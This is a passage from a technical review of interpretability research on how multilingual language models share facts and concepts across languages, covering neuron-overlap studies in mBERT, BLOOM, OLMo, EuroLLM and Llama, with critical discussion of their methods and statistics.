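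*Alignment without Transfer* (2026), a study of how tokenisation affects what languages share during training, adds the missing correction for chance. It measures the overlap between two languages' lists of knowledge neurons for the same fact, as a fraction of all the neurons on either list, and subtracts the overlap expected for different facts. A neuron that appears for every fact therefore no longer counts as evidence of sharing. Giving a language a fairer share of the model's vocabulary generally increased this corrected overlap for German, French and Arabic, but much less for Chinese. The pattern held whether the lists contained 50 neurons or 500, and generally held between models with nearly equal accuracy on factual questions, so better recall alone doesn't explain it. Some of the overlap between languages is therefore specific to the fact, but its size depends on the pair of languages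 and on how the model splits their words.

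## One fact in thirty languages in mBERT

The overlap between two languages' neurons may also vary from fact to fact. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues compared mBERT's neurons for the same fact in 30 languages. They then searched mBERT's training text for each fact to see whether the model could have learned it in the language of the question or had probably transferred it from another language.

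They began with all 53 languages in mLAMA. Accuracy was low, at 19.07% in English, 18.15% in Indonesian and 8.85% on average. The neuron comparison needs facts that mBERT gets right, so they kept the 30 languages with the highest accuracy, the lowest of which was Estonian at about 5%. This excluded Russian (1.90%) and Japanese (1.34%), though a low score doesn't prove that mBERT lacks the facts. On single-token answers, mBERT scored 15.34% in Japanese and 15.27% in Italian, but Japanese had only 126 such answers, compared with 1,675 in Italian. Across languages, accuracy had a strong negative correlation with the number of tokens in the answers (−0.81) and at most a moderate positive correlation with the amount of Wikipedia text (0.51).

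### Neurons that set one fact apart

To choose the neurons, Zhao and colleagues used PROBELESS, a method that Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, developed for grammar. To find neurons for grammatical number, for example, the method averages each neuron's value over singular words and over plural words, and ranks the neurons by the difference. With more than two categories, it adds up the differences between all pairs:

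r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the neuron's average value for category z. The name refers to the fact that the method trains no classifier, or "probe".

Zhao and colleagues study facts instead of grammatical categories. They record each neuron's value at the blank and compare it with the neuron's values on other facts with the same relation that mBERT also gets right. The 50 neurons that deviate most are the fact's "active" neurons. A neuron with a value of 5 on every question about where someone worked scores zero, so this comparison, unlike attribution scores, filters out neurons that favour city names in general. A neuron with a value of 0.2 for one person and an average of 3 for everyone else scores 2.8 and may make the list, so "active" neurons are those with unusual values, even values close to zero. A neuron on the list may also respond only to the person's name or only to the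 answer, and not to the link between them.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether mBERT uses the neurons that PROBELESS selects. They shifted the values of 50 neurons for Spanish gender in the second layer from one gender's average towards the other's. The model then got 49% of the words wrong, and 37% of all its predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting 50 such neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases. Such neurons can affect the output, at least for grammar, even when ablation suggests that they don't matter. Zhao and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons for facts, so their lists show which neurons distinguish a fact, but not which ones mBERT needs to recall it.

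### English with German, Indonesian with Malay

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is the query "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___", about the British prime minister. English and German show similar patterns of active neurons, as do Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differ. They conclude that mBERT can represent a single fact in a shared way for some languages and separately for others.

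The answer is presumably London, which is spelled the same in all four languages, so the answer word can't explain the split. The resemblance between Indonesian and Malay is less informative. The two languages are so close that the queries may be almost identical, and similar text should produce similar activity whether or not the model connects the languages.

Zhao and colleagues measured sharing over many facts with the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of 50 have k neurons in common, it equals k / (100 − k). The average over all pairs of languages was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons out of 50. English and Chinese had 0.21, or about 17, which Zhao and colleagues describe as relatively low, though it is only about two neurons below the average.

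Two random lists of 50 neurons would share less than one neuron on average, so an overlap of 19 is far above chance. But PROBELESS ranks raw differences, so a neuron whose values vary widely can reach the top 50 for many unrelated facts. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the lists for different facts overlap.

The similarities follow no clear geographical pattern, although mBERT tends to get the same facts right in neighbouring languages such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. Zhao and colleagues infer that sharing depends largely on the particular fact. Their evidence for this is mainly examples, since averages don't show how much facts differ. For some facts about who developed a product, English and Chinese had similar active neurons, often because the same token, such as "Google", appears in both. This overlap may reflect a shared word more than a shared concept.

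### Searching Wikipedia for the source

The same neurons could come to encode a fact in two languages in different ways. mBERT might learn the fact separately from English and Chinese text and end up using the same neurons for both. Or it might learn the fact from English text alone and apply it in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues call the first case "shared" and the second "transferred".

To separate them, they searched copies of Wikipedia from October and November 2018, shortly before mBERT's release. They split the articles into passages of up to 512 tokens, mBERT's maximum input length during training. If a fact's subject and object appeared in the same passage, they counted the fact as present in that language. If the fact was absent and mBERT still answered correctly, it was a candidate for transfer. Such candidates made up 6% of the correct answers in English, compared with 62% in Albanian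 and 76% in Afrikaans.

Many of these answers need no transfer, because a model can guess them from the question. The answer in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega" repeats a word from the subject, and a model could guess from the name alone that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean. In a shorter version of the paper from 2025, Zhao and colleagues report that, on average across languages, repeated words accounted for 25.8% of the correct answers without a source and names for 22.0%. A model could therefore have guessed about half of them.

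They treat the other 52.2% as likely transfers. Some of these facts are hard to guess, such as the American network that first aired the series *Crime & Punishment*. Others can be guessed from a person's name, such as Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain's birth in Paris and Aleksandar Novaković's in Belgrade. The rule for names misses these because it covers languages, countries and religions but not birthplaces, so the true share of guessable answers is probably above half.

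The search for sources also makes mistakes. One of the Afrikaans facts supposedly without a source is that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. Some passage in the Afrikaans Wikipedia very likely mentions both, so the search probably missed some sources, and the figure of 76% is probably too high. The search can also count a passage as a source when it isn't one, since a passage that mentions Pitt and London need not say that he worked there. *ECLeKTic* (2025), a later test of cross-lingual transfer, starts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages and tests models on their content in the others.

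### Fact frequency in OLMo

mBERT is an encoder, a model that reads the words on both sides of a blank, and Zhao and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to large models that generate text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied a model of that type, OLMo-7B. Its developers have released both its training text, which is mostly English, and copies of the model saved during training. Liu and colleagues tested about 120 of these copies on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, up to the point where the model had seen 1.7 trillion tokens.

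They counted the documents that contain both a fact's subject and its object, rather than only checking whether the fact appears in the training text. In the last saved copy of the model, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer, with all languages pooled. The correlation was already 0.95 after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly improved after that.

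A correlation with a probability presumably describes groups of facts with similar counts, and predicting individual facts is harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated facts the model recalled from facts it didn't. They report accuracies between 60% and 84% and call frequency a strong predictor for many languages. But in Arabic the model fails on most facts, so a rule that always predicts failure would also score well. Their counts allow a comparison with such a rule. The figures below leave out facts whose subject and object have the same spelling in another of the languages:

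| Language | Threshold (documents) | Accuracy of threshold | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome | Recalled facts below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 of 210 |
| Chinese | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 of 313 |
| Russian | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 of 336 |
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 of 747 |
| French | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% | 134 of 570 |
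| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 of 497 |

The threshold barely improves on a rule that ignores frequency, except in Spanish. In Arabic, it classifies one more fact correctly. On average, OLMo recalls more frequent facts more often, but a fact's count in a given language is a weak predictor of whether OLMo will recall it.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the recalled facts below the threshold to transfer from English. These facts are concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. Languages written in the Latin script benefit across a wider range of relations, and Ukrainian seems to benefit from Russian. Only 16 of the 134 facts in French, and none in Arabic, have the same answer string as in English, so identical answer words are not the main reason for the transfer.

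These numbers are weaker evidence for transfer than they appear. An Arabic fact counts as low-frequency if it appears in fewer than 3,485 documents, so some low-frequency facts could still appear often enough for the model to learn them from Arabic text. Most facts in languages with other scripts, however, appear rarely or never. The model will also guess some answers correctly where there are only a few possibilities.

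Liu and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for each question and its English version. The states were more similar for rare facts the model recalled than for rare facts it got wrong, which fits transfer through a common representation. However, this difference became clear only after about 50,000 steps. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model could already recall more than 60% of these facts by step 20,000, so the greater similarity can't be what first let the model recall them.

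### Removing facts from the training text, or inventing them

Liu and colleagues note that finding the causes would require changing the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this with a 572-million-parameter model that they trained first on English and then mainly on Persian. They tested it on 500 facts, each with four plausible wrong answers.

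With the full Persian text, the model got 46.6% of the Persian questions right. Accuracy fell only to 40.0% when Oji and colleagues removed every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, and to 32.4% when they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject. Removing a similar amount of other text did not lower accuracy. The model can therefore learn a fact whose subject and object never occur in the same sentence, and a search for sentences that contain both would wrongly label that fact as transferred. Zhao and colleagues searched longer passages and Liu and colleagues counted whole documents, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

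The English-only model scored 26.0% on the same Persian questions, so a score of 32.4% allows for only a little transfer. Some did occur, since under the strictest removal the model answered 39.9% of the Persian questions correctly if it knew the fact in English, and 24.4% if it didn't. Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. For facts the model knew in English, accuracy was near the floor when the subject had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and 46% to 51% when it had between 100,000 and 10 million.

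This test may underestimate transfer, because a model that never sees a person's name in Persian has little chance to connect it with the English name. Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. The repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy, so the test may still underestimate transfer.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided the search for sources by inventing 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each fact into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They estimated how much an exposure in one language improved answers in the other, as a percentage of the improvement from an exposure in the same language. This was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models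 with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion. At 0.9%, about 110 exposures in the other language improve answers as much as one in the language of the question.

Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English with identical grammar and vocabulary but separate token numbers. Transfer between the copies was effectively zero. It rose to 82.7% when each pair of matching tokens shared half of their input vector throughout training. This strengthens the "Google" example, since a name with the same tokens in two languages already connects them in the model. Transfer without shared tokens may still be possible, because these models had far less training than OLMo, and the invented companies lacked the prominence of the subjects that transferred best into Persian.

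In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) link transfer directly to shared internal states, though only in models with about 2 million parameters and artificial languages. They measured how similar a model's states were for the same fact in two languages, relative to different facts in one language. Across training runs, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on facts the model had seen only in the other language. Models that kept the languages apart early in training transferred facts poorly later. The separation was stronger when the language helped to predict the answer, as it does when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. One model transferred years of birth and death perfectly but not cities, although it recalled both perfectly in the language it had learned them in.

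## Concept neurons during the training of BLOOM

In the very small models that Blum and colleagues trained, facts transferred poorly if the model kept its languages apart early on. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for a similar early separation in BLOOM, a multilingual model that the BigScience collaboration released in 2022 along with copies saved during training. They studied concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", instead of facts. They conclude that the neurons for a concept are at first tied to one language and that the languages later share many of them. Most of their results come from the version with 560 million parameters and 24 layers, but they found the same trends in the 7-billion-parameter version and in a small model that they trained on 16 languages.

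### Finding the neurons for a concept

The method comes from work on English. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) defines a concept by two sets of sentences, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. A neuron is an "expert" on the concept if its activation distinguishes the two sets. These experts are unrelated to the expert blocks of some recent models, so "concept neuron" is a clearer name. Because the examples define the concept, the method can separate "lead" the metal from "lead" in a race.

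Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 word senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. For each sense, they took 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contain it and 1,000 that illustrate other senses, and machine-translated them all into the other languages. In each language, they then looked for neurons that separate the two sets, for example Spanish sentences about earthquakes from other Spanish sentences. This comparison doesn't select neurons that respond to Spanish in general, since both sets are in Spanish.

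A neuron's value for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. Average precision measures how close to the top the earthquake sentences are when all sentences are sorted by this value. If there are two earthquake sentences and they come first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, which averages 0.83. A perfect neuron scores 1, and one that ranks the sentences at random scores about the share of earthquake sentences in the whole set, which is 0.09 for 100 among 1,100 and 0.5 for 1,000 among 2,000. Because this baseline depends on the set, scores can be compared between neurons for the same concept but not between concepts.

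A neuron can score well without encoding anything as general as a concept. One token is enough to produce a high value, so a neuron that responds only to the word "terremoto" would pick out the Spanish earthquake sentences almost perfectly. Even before training, when the weights are random, some neurons separate the sentences better than others. Riemenschneider and Frank found these neurons mostly in the first layer, where they can only reflect which words a sentence contains.

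### One sixth in common

For each concept, they compared the 500 best neurons in one language with the 500 best in another. Late in training, a pair of languages shared about one sixth of them on average, or some 83. BLOOM-560M has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of 500 would have two or three in common. (Riemenschneider and Frank set the overlap against "more than 200 million MLP parameters", but those are the individual weights, about 2,000 per neuron.)

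The overlap is far above chance, but even at the end of training, about 417 of the 500 neurons that best detect a concept in Spanish are not among the 500 best in English. Some may have only just missed the English list, so Riemenschneider and Frank also correlated the scores of all neurons between languages. The correlation was weak at training step 1,000, much stronger by step 100,000, and hardly changed from there to step 400,000. It was high for related languages with a common script, such as Hindi and Marathi. It was also high among Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have four different scripts, so shared word pieces can't be the whole explanation.

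The shared neurons are mostly in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also contain many concept neurons, but languages share few of them, as one would expect if these neurons detect particular words. By contrast, knowledge neurons shared by English and Chinese were mostly in the last one or two layers of mBERT and mGPT. The two results don't conflict, because an attribution score measures a neuron's effect on the answer, while average precision measures how well it detects something in the input.

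The choice of senses could inflate the overlap, because the 200 senses include "senator", "minister", "politician" and "election". A neuron that responds to politics in general would separate sentences about any of these from random sentences, in every language, without being specific to one sense. Riemenschneider and Frank do not report how much the neuron lists for *different* concepts overlap, so the number of such neurons among the 83 is unknown.

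The translation can also affect the overlap between languages. The Spanish and English sentences have the same content, down to the names and dates. If many of the earthquake sentences mention Japan, a neuron for Japan will look like an earthquake neuron in both languages. Using sentences written independently in each language would remove this effect. Translation errors, such as a wrong translation of "bar" or "march", make the languages look less alike. But the sentences were the same at every stage of training, so neither effect easily explains why the overlap grew.

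### How easily the language can be read off

Riemenschneider and Frank also trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict a sentence's language from the hidden state at one random token. At step 1,000, the classifiers did well in every layer. At step 400,000, accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. Accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and returned to its earlier level in the last layers, where the model has to produce a word in a particular language.

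They read this as a first sign that the middle layers come to represent content more independently of language. The dip around layer 14 fits this reading, because it falls among the layers where languages share the most concept neurons. The lowest figure fits less well, because it is in the first layer, where languages share few. It may be low because the language of a comma or a name can't be identified without context, and the first layer has mixed in the surrounding words only once. However, this doesn't explain the better result at step 1,000. With dozens of languages to choose from, 57% is still far above chance, so the language has become harder to identify but is still present.

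### Spanish neurons and English text

To see how concept neurons affect the output, Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish and fixed each at its median value on Spanish sentences containing the concept. The model then wrote text from an empty prompt, so only these neurons provided a topic or a language. They generated 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts and used a program to detect the languages of the texts.

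At step 1,000, the model produced mainly punctuation. At step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish, with some English, Portuguese and Chinese, and the earthquake neurons produced Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes. By step 100,000, most of the text was in English. French and Chinese became more prominent at steps 200,000 and 300,000, and at step 400,000 English was well ahead, with much less Spanish. One of the late texts from the Spanish earthquake neurons begins "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." Neurons found in Chinese text also shifted from Chinese to English. Neurons found in Swahili text never produced a notable amount of Swahili.

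Riemenschneider and Frank measured the language of these texts but gave only examples of their content, so it is unclear how often the texts expressed the concept. The examples vary, and at step 400,000 the earthquake neurons found in Chinese produced an English passage about risks to a city and its infrastructure that doesn't mention an earthquake.

Forcing neurons on also shows only that they *can* bring about a concept. Suau and colleagues included a good control when they did this in GPT-2, an English model. Forcing on the 30 best neurons for "man" made "he" more likely after "The nurse said that" than forcing on 30 lower-ranked or random neurons did. But setting concept neurons to zero did not remove the concept, so the model did not depend on them. Riemenschneider and Frank report no ablation.

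The intervention is also strong. If the fixed values come from each neuron's highest activation in a sentence, as in the original method, 500 neurons stay near their peak on every token, which wouldn't happen in ordinary text. Fixing 200 neurons for "bird", about 0.05% of those examined, made GPT-2 repeat "bird" over and over. In BLOOM-560M, 500 neurons are about 0.5% of all feed-forward neurons.

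### English as the default

BLOOM may simply write English when nothing indicates another language. Riemenschneider and Frank do not report what the unaltered model writes from an empty prompt, but Kojima, Okimura and colleagues report this for the 1.7-billion-parameter version in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024). They used the same method to find neurons for a language instead of a concept, and fixed the activations of the 1,000 neurons most active on that language and the 1,000 least active.

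| Language | Share of training text | Texts from the unaltered model | Texts with that language's neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 37% | 88% |
| Chinese | 16.2% | 6% | 90% |
| French | 12.9% | 13% | 98% |
| Spanish | 10.8% | 18% | 97% |

English was the most common language without any intervention. If the smaller BLOOM behaves similarly, we would expect mostly English text at step 400,000 from neurons that encode a topic but no language. This result supports the claim that the neurons are no longer tied to Spanish, but it is not evidence that concepts have a special connection to English. The Swahili result is also less surprising, because the model would rarely write Swahili by default.

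However, a default can't explain the texts from step 10,000. Neurons found in Spanish produced mainly Spanish text and neurons found in Chinese produced Chinese text, so at that stage they must have carried information about the language as well as the topic. The experiment suggests that, at least for these two languages, concept and language start out joined and later separate.

It is harder to tell how completely they separate. Some neurons could still be additive mixed units, with an activation of 4 on Spanish earthquake texts and 2 on English ones. Fixing them at 4 would push the model towards Spanish, but perhaps not enough to overcome a strong tendency to write in English. The most useful control would be the unaltered model's output at each step. If 18% of its texts are in Spanish and fixing the neurons raises this to 30%, the neurons still carry some Spanish signal, even though most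 of the output is in English. If the share stays at 18%, they carry no detectable Spanish signal. A second control would fix 500 random neurons at their typical values on Spanish text, to check whether any such group has the same effect.

Neither control would show that the neurons work in every language. To test this, the experimenter could begin the text with a few words of French. If the neurons found in Spanish then produced a French text about earthquakes, they would encode the concept in a form that also works in other languages.

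Turning on all 500 Spanish neurons produces English text about the concept, although 417 of them are not on the English list. The 83 shared neurons might be enough to cause this. Alternatively, some neurons might respond only to Spanish words but have an effect that is not specific to Spanish. For example, a neuron's key could match only "terremoto", while the value it adds to the hidden state represents earthquakes in any language. Turning on the 83 shared neurons and the 417 others separately would help distinguish these explanations.

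### Compression and other explanations

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the growing overlap to compression. A model has limited capacity, and once it can't store a separate version of every concept for every language, a shared version saves space. As evidence, they show that a neuron's score in one language became a better predictor of its score in another as training went on. This confirms that sharing increased, but something other than compression could have caused it. If limited capacity is the reason, smaller models should share more than larger ones trained on the same text. They report similar trends in both sizes of BLOOM but do not test this prediction.

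*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that compression is the whole explanation. It compares models each trained on a single language, so the languages never competed for space. For every pair of languages, the models' hidden states were still more alike than shuffled controls, and rotating one model's states recovered the other's. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the languages themselves and the world they describe. But a rotation mixes all the coordinates of the hidden state, so it doesn't match individual neurons in one model to neurons in the other. Compression could still help explain why a single model uses the same neurons for two languages.

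Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed learned features instead of neurons in the 1-billion-parameter BLOOM. They trained a second network on the middle layer of three saved copies of the model at once so they could track the same feature across copies. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects. After 6 billion tokens of training, many important features were specific to one language, such as one for English main verbs, and the shared ones mostly detected punctuation. But a feature for "boss", which responds to "chief", "jefe", "chefe" and a Hindi equivalent, already mattered about as much as it did after 55 billion tokens.

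Bayazit and colleagues also compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. With only ten features per list, the dip may mean little, but the overlap did not grow at a steady rate. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. They suggest that languages with more complex agreement may keep features of their own.

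### Shared concepts in EuroLLM

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about timing in *When Meanings Meet*. They had 26 saved copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, translate single nouns. While the model translated "skirt" from Estonian to French, they replaced its hidden states at the last token of the Estonian word, from layer 10 onwards, with the average states for "mill" from translations between other languages. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the averaged states carry the concept in a form the model can express in French.

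Körner and colleagues tested 256 pairs of nouns, averaging over at least 30 combinations of languages for each. For most language pairs, even early in training, the model produced the replacement concept correctly at least as often as when it translated that word normally. For comparison, they used states from a task in which the model only copied an English word. When the output was English, these states worked best at first, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average over other languages. They infer that language-specific representations "do not strongly precede" shared ones.

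The apparent conflict with the BLOOM results may arise because the earliest copy of EuroLLM had already seen about 48 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues found BLOOM's language-specific features after 6 billion tokens, probably close to the stage at which the Spanish neurons still produced Spanish. EuroLLM could have gone through a similar phase before its first saved copy. Körner and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, whose first copy dates from about 1 billion tokens. The method became more successful as OLMo-2 trained, but this may be because its training data was almost entirely English, so it was exposed to other languages slowly. These experiments also replace whole hidden states, which could represent "mill" in the same way for two languages even if different neurons produced that representation.

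Native speakers checked the outputs by hand, and their findings affect how the accuracy scores should be interpreted. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In ordinary translation the model chose "avocado", but after the replacement it chose "attorney", the answer in the dataset. The average over many languages contains only the sense they share, so the score rises even though the model hasn't become better at translation. Answers counted as wrong were also often close in meaning, such as "dress" for "skirt", and completely wrong answers became rarer or stayed about as common during training.

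In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, its developers replaced translations paired mainly with English with texts aligned across several languages. Translation accuracy then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the aligned texts helped, but the share of high-quality text also rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

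A model's internal representations of two languages can become more alike without its answers becoming more consistent between them. *Alignment without Transfer* measures how similarly a model ranks the possible answers to the same factual question in two languages. For languages with the same script, this consistency reached 0.75 to 0.80 after only 2 billion tokens and changed little afterwards, although the internal representations kept becoming more alike. For languages with different scripts, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 over all of training.

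### Shared neurons across model generations

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared different models instead of training stages of one model. (This is a different Chen from the one in the knowledge-neuron studies.) They examined 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They defined a neuron as any row or column of a weight table, including those in the attention blocks. They counted a neuron as related to a language if removing it changed the output by more than a set amount on each of 1,000 sentences in that language. They estimated this from the change in the output of the neuron's own layer.

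Neurons related to all six languages are "shared", and a language's remaining neurons are "exclusive". Each group makes up roughly 0.3% of the model. The name "exclusive" is misleading, since by the paper's formula a neuron that matters for five of the six languages is "exclusive" in all five, so it need not be language-bound in the sense used here.

Newer models had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones. Within a series of similarly sized models, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests. But a series like this has only three models, and any two quantities that rise with each generation will tend to correlate strongly. Newer models also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, which could raise both the ratio and the scores.

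Chen and colleagues then switched off each group and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Switching off either group raised perplexity sharply, while switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. In older models, such as Qwen1.5, the two groups mattered about equally per neuron. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than switching off the exclusive ones. This exaggerates the difference in prediction error, because perplexity grows exponentially with the average error. If perplexity starts at 10, raising the error by 2 increases it by about 64, and raising the error by 9 increases it by about 81,000. The second increase in perplexity is over 1,000 times the first, but the increase in error is only 4.5 times as large.

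Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons have become "language-agnostic" and support abstract thought. This is hard to establish because their selection rule only picks neurons that matter for every sentence, whatever its subject. It would exclude a neuron for earthquakes even if that neuron responded to earthquakes in all six languages. In the table of response patterns at the start, the shared neurons would have the row 4, 4, 4, 4. They may do something that all text requires, such as keeping the hidden state in a normal range. The concept neurons in BLOOM are better evidence that languages share meanings, although the overlap there is only one sixth.

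Chen and colleagues trained one group of neurons at a time on general text. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared neurons raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 5.7 points over five languages, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive neurons and 0.7 for random ones. Individual results are noisy, though, since training random neurons raised the German score by 6.0 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons worked better, raising accuracy by 4.0 points. On MMMLU, a multilingual exam that depends more on factual knowledge, no group gained more than 1.7 points on average in any of the three models they trained.

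## Units that respond to a concept in some languages only

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) classify neurons that are active in several languages but not all as "partial-shared". They gave a model the same input in ten languages, including English, German, Thai and Chinese, and recorded each feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. They counted a neuron as active in a language if its activation exceeded zero. Neurons active in every language are "all-shared", those active in exactly one are "specific", and those active in none are "non-activated".

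Their main model was BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM further trained to follow instructions. They also tested BLOOM itself, XGLM, mT0 and Llama 2. They used three tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the second, it completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". In the third, it reads an invented fact in one language and answers a question about it in another.

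On the questions about capitals, fewer than 1% of BLOOMZ's neurons were all-shared and more than 20% were partial-shared. The other two tasks involved far more all-shared neurons. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies more on shared neurons than factual recall does. But the prompts differ in their last token, the only token the researchers measured. The XNLI prompt ends in a question mark and the invented-fact prompt in a colon, while "The capital of France is" ends in a word that changes with the language. A neuron that responds to question marks would be all-shared on XNLI whatever the task required. Asking for capitals in a prompt that ends in a question mark would show how much of the difference comes from punctuation.

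### Where the 91.6% comes from

The first version of the paper stated that all-shared neurons were under 30% of the total yet contributed 91.6% to the correct German answers on XNLI. The latest version puts their share of BLOOMZ's neurons at 9.85%. When Wang and colleagues set these neurons to zero, German accuracy fell from 41.8% to 3.5%, a relative fall of 91.6%, which is almost certainly the source of the earlier figure. Relative falls like this are not shares of a total, since those for German in Llama 2 are 92% for the all-shared neurons and 71% for the non-activated ones, which add up to far more than 100%.

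The paper also defines a contribution score, which really is a share:

Cᵢ = |aᵢ| ‖vᵢ‖ / Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖vⱼ‖

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. A neuron scores highly if it adds a lot, whether or not this helps the answer. A second measure, the effective score, measures how far the neuron's addition points towards the correct answer's token. On the invented-fact task in English, the all-shared neurons' effective scores ran from −0.94 to 1.85, with an average of 0.07, so some of them push strongly towards the correct answer and others push away from it.

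The ablations in Llama 2 are more informative because they include random neurons for comparison. Averaged over nine languages, the XNLI results are:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48.0% |
| All-shared | 22.4% | 5.2% |
| Partial-shared | 17.5% | 48.9% |
| Specific | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Non-activated | 55.4% | 13.2% |
| Random | 15% | 45.3% |
| Random | 25% | 40.8% |
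| Random | 55% | 27.0% |

The all-shared neurons clearly matter more than an equal number of random ones, but it is less clear what they do. XNLI has three possible answers in equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same one would score 33%. A score of 5.2% almost certainly means that the model had mostly stopped giving any of the three. The ablation seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer at all, so it is weak evidence about whether these neurons represent the meaning of the sentences.

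### Whether "active" means anything

Setting the non-activated neurons to zero reduced accuracy to 13.2%, compared with 27.0% for a random group of the same size, so a neuron can affect the output even when its activation is not above zero. The activation functions let through small negative values, which Llama 2's gated blocks can enlarge, and these contributions add up over half the neurons in the model. In BLOOMZ's upper layers, the non-activated neurons' contribution scores on XNLI sum to about as much as those of the all-shared neurons.

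An activation above zero doesn't show that a neuron encodes the concept either. In the table of activation patterns for earthquakes and joy, the concept neuron (4, 4, 0, 0) and the additive neuron (4, 2, 2, 0) are both all-shared on texts about earthquakes. A neuron with a value of 4 on every text is also all-shared. The language neuron (4, 0, 4, 0) and the combination-only neuron (4, 0, 0, 0) are both specific.

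On texts about joy, only the language neuron and the always-on neuron keep their types. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept its type across all the questions about capitals, and that fewer than 10% of non-activated neurons stayed non-activated. This surprised them, but neurons that respond to particular countries or cities should behave this way.

Noise would have the same effect. Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently in each of the ten languages. The neuron will be partial-shared on 98.8% of inputs, although it responds to nothing. The partial-shared category therefore includes both any neurons that respond to a concept in only some languages and neurons whose activation is merely near the threshold.

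Wang and colleagues also tried to turn specific and partial-shared neurons into all-shared ones by raising their activation to just above zero in the languages where they were inactive. Average accuracy on XNLI rose by about half a point. Since the inactive values were at or below zero, raising them this way is nearly the same as switching the neurons off in those languages, so it changes their category without making them respond to the concept.

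### Dividing a response into three parts

A better approach uses the size of the response instead of its sign. Let a(c, l) be a neuron's average activation on texts about concept c in language l. It can be written as

a(c, l) = m + C(c) + L(l) + R(c, l)

where m is the neuron's average over all the texts. C(c) is the difference between the concept's average and m, and L(l) is the same difference for the language. R(c, l) is whatever remains, the part due to the combination.

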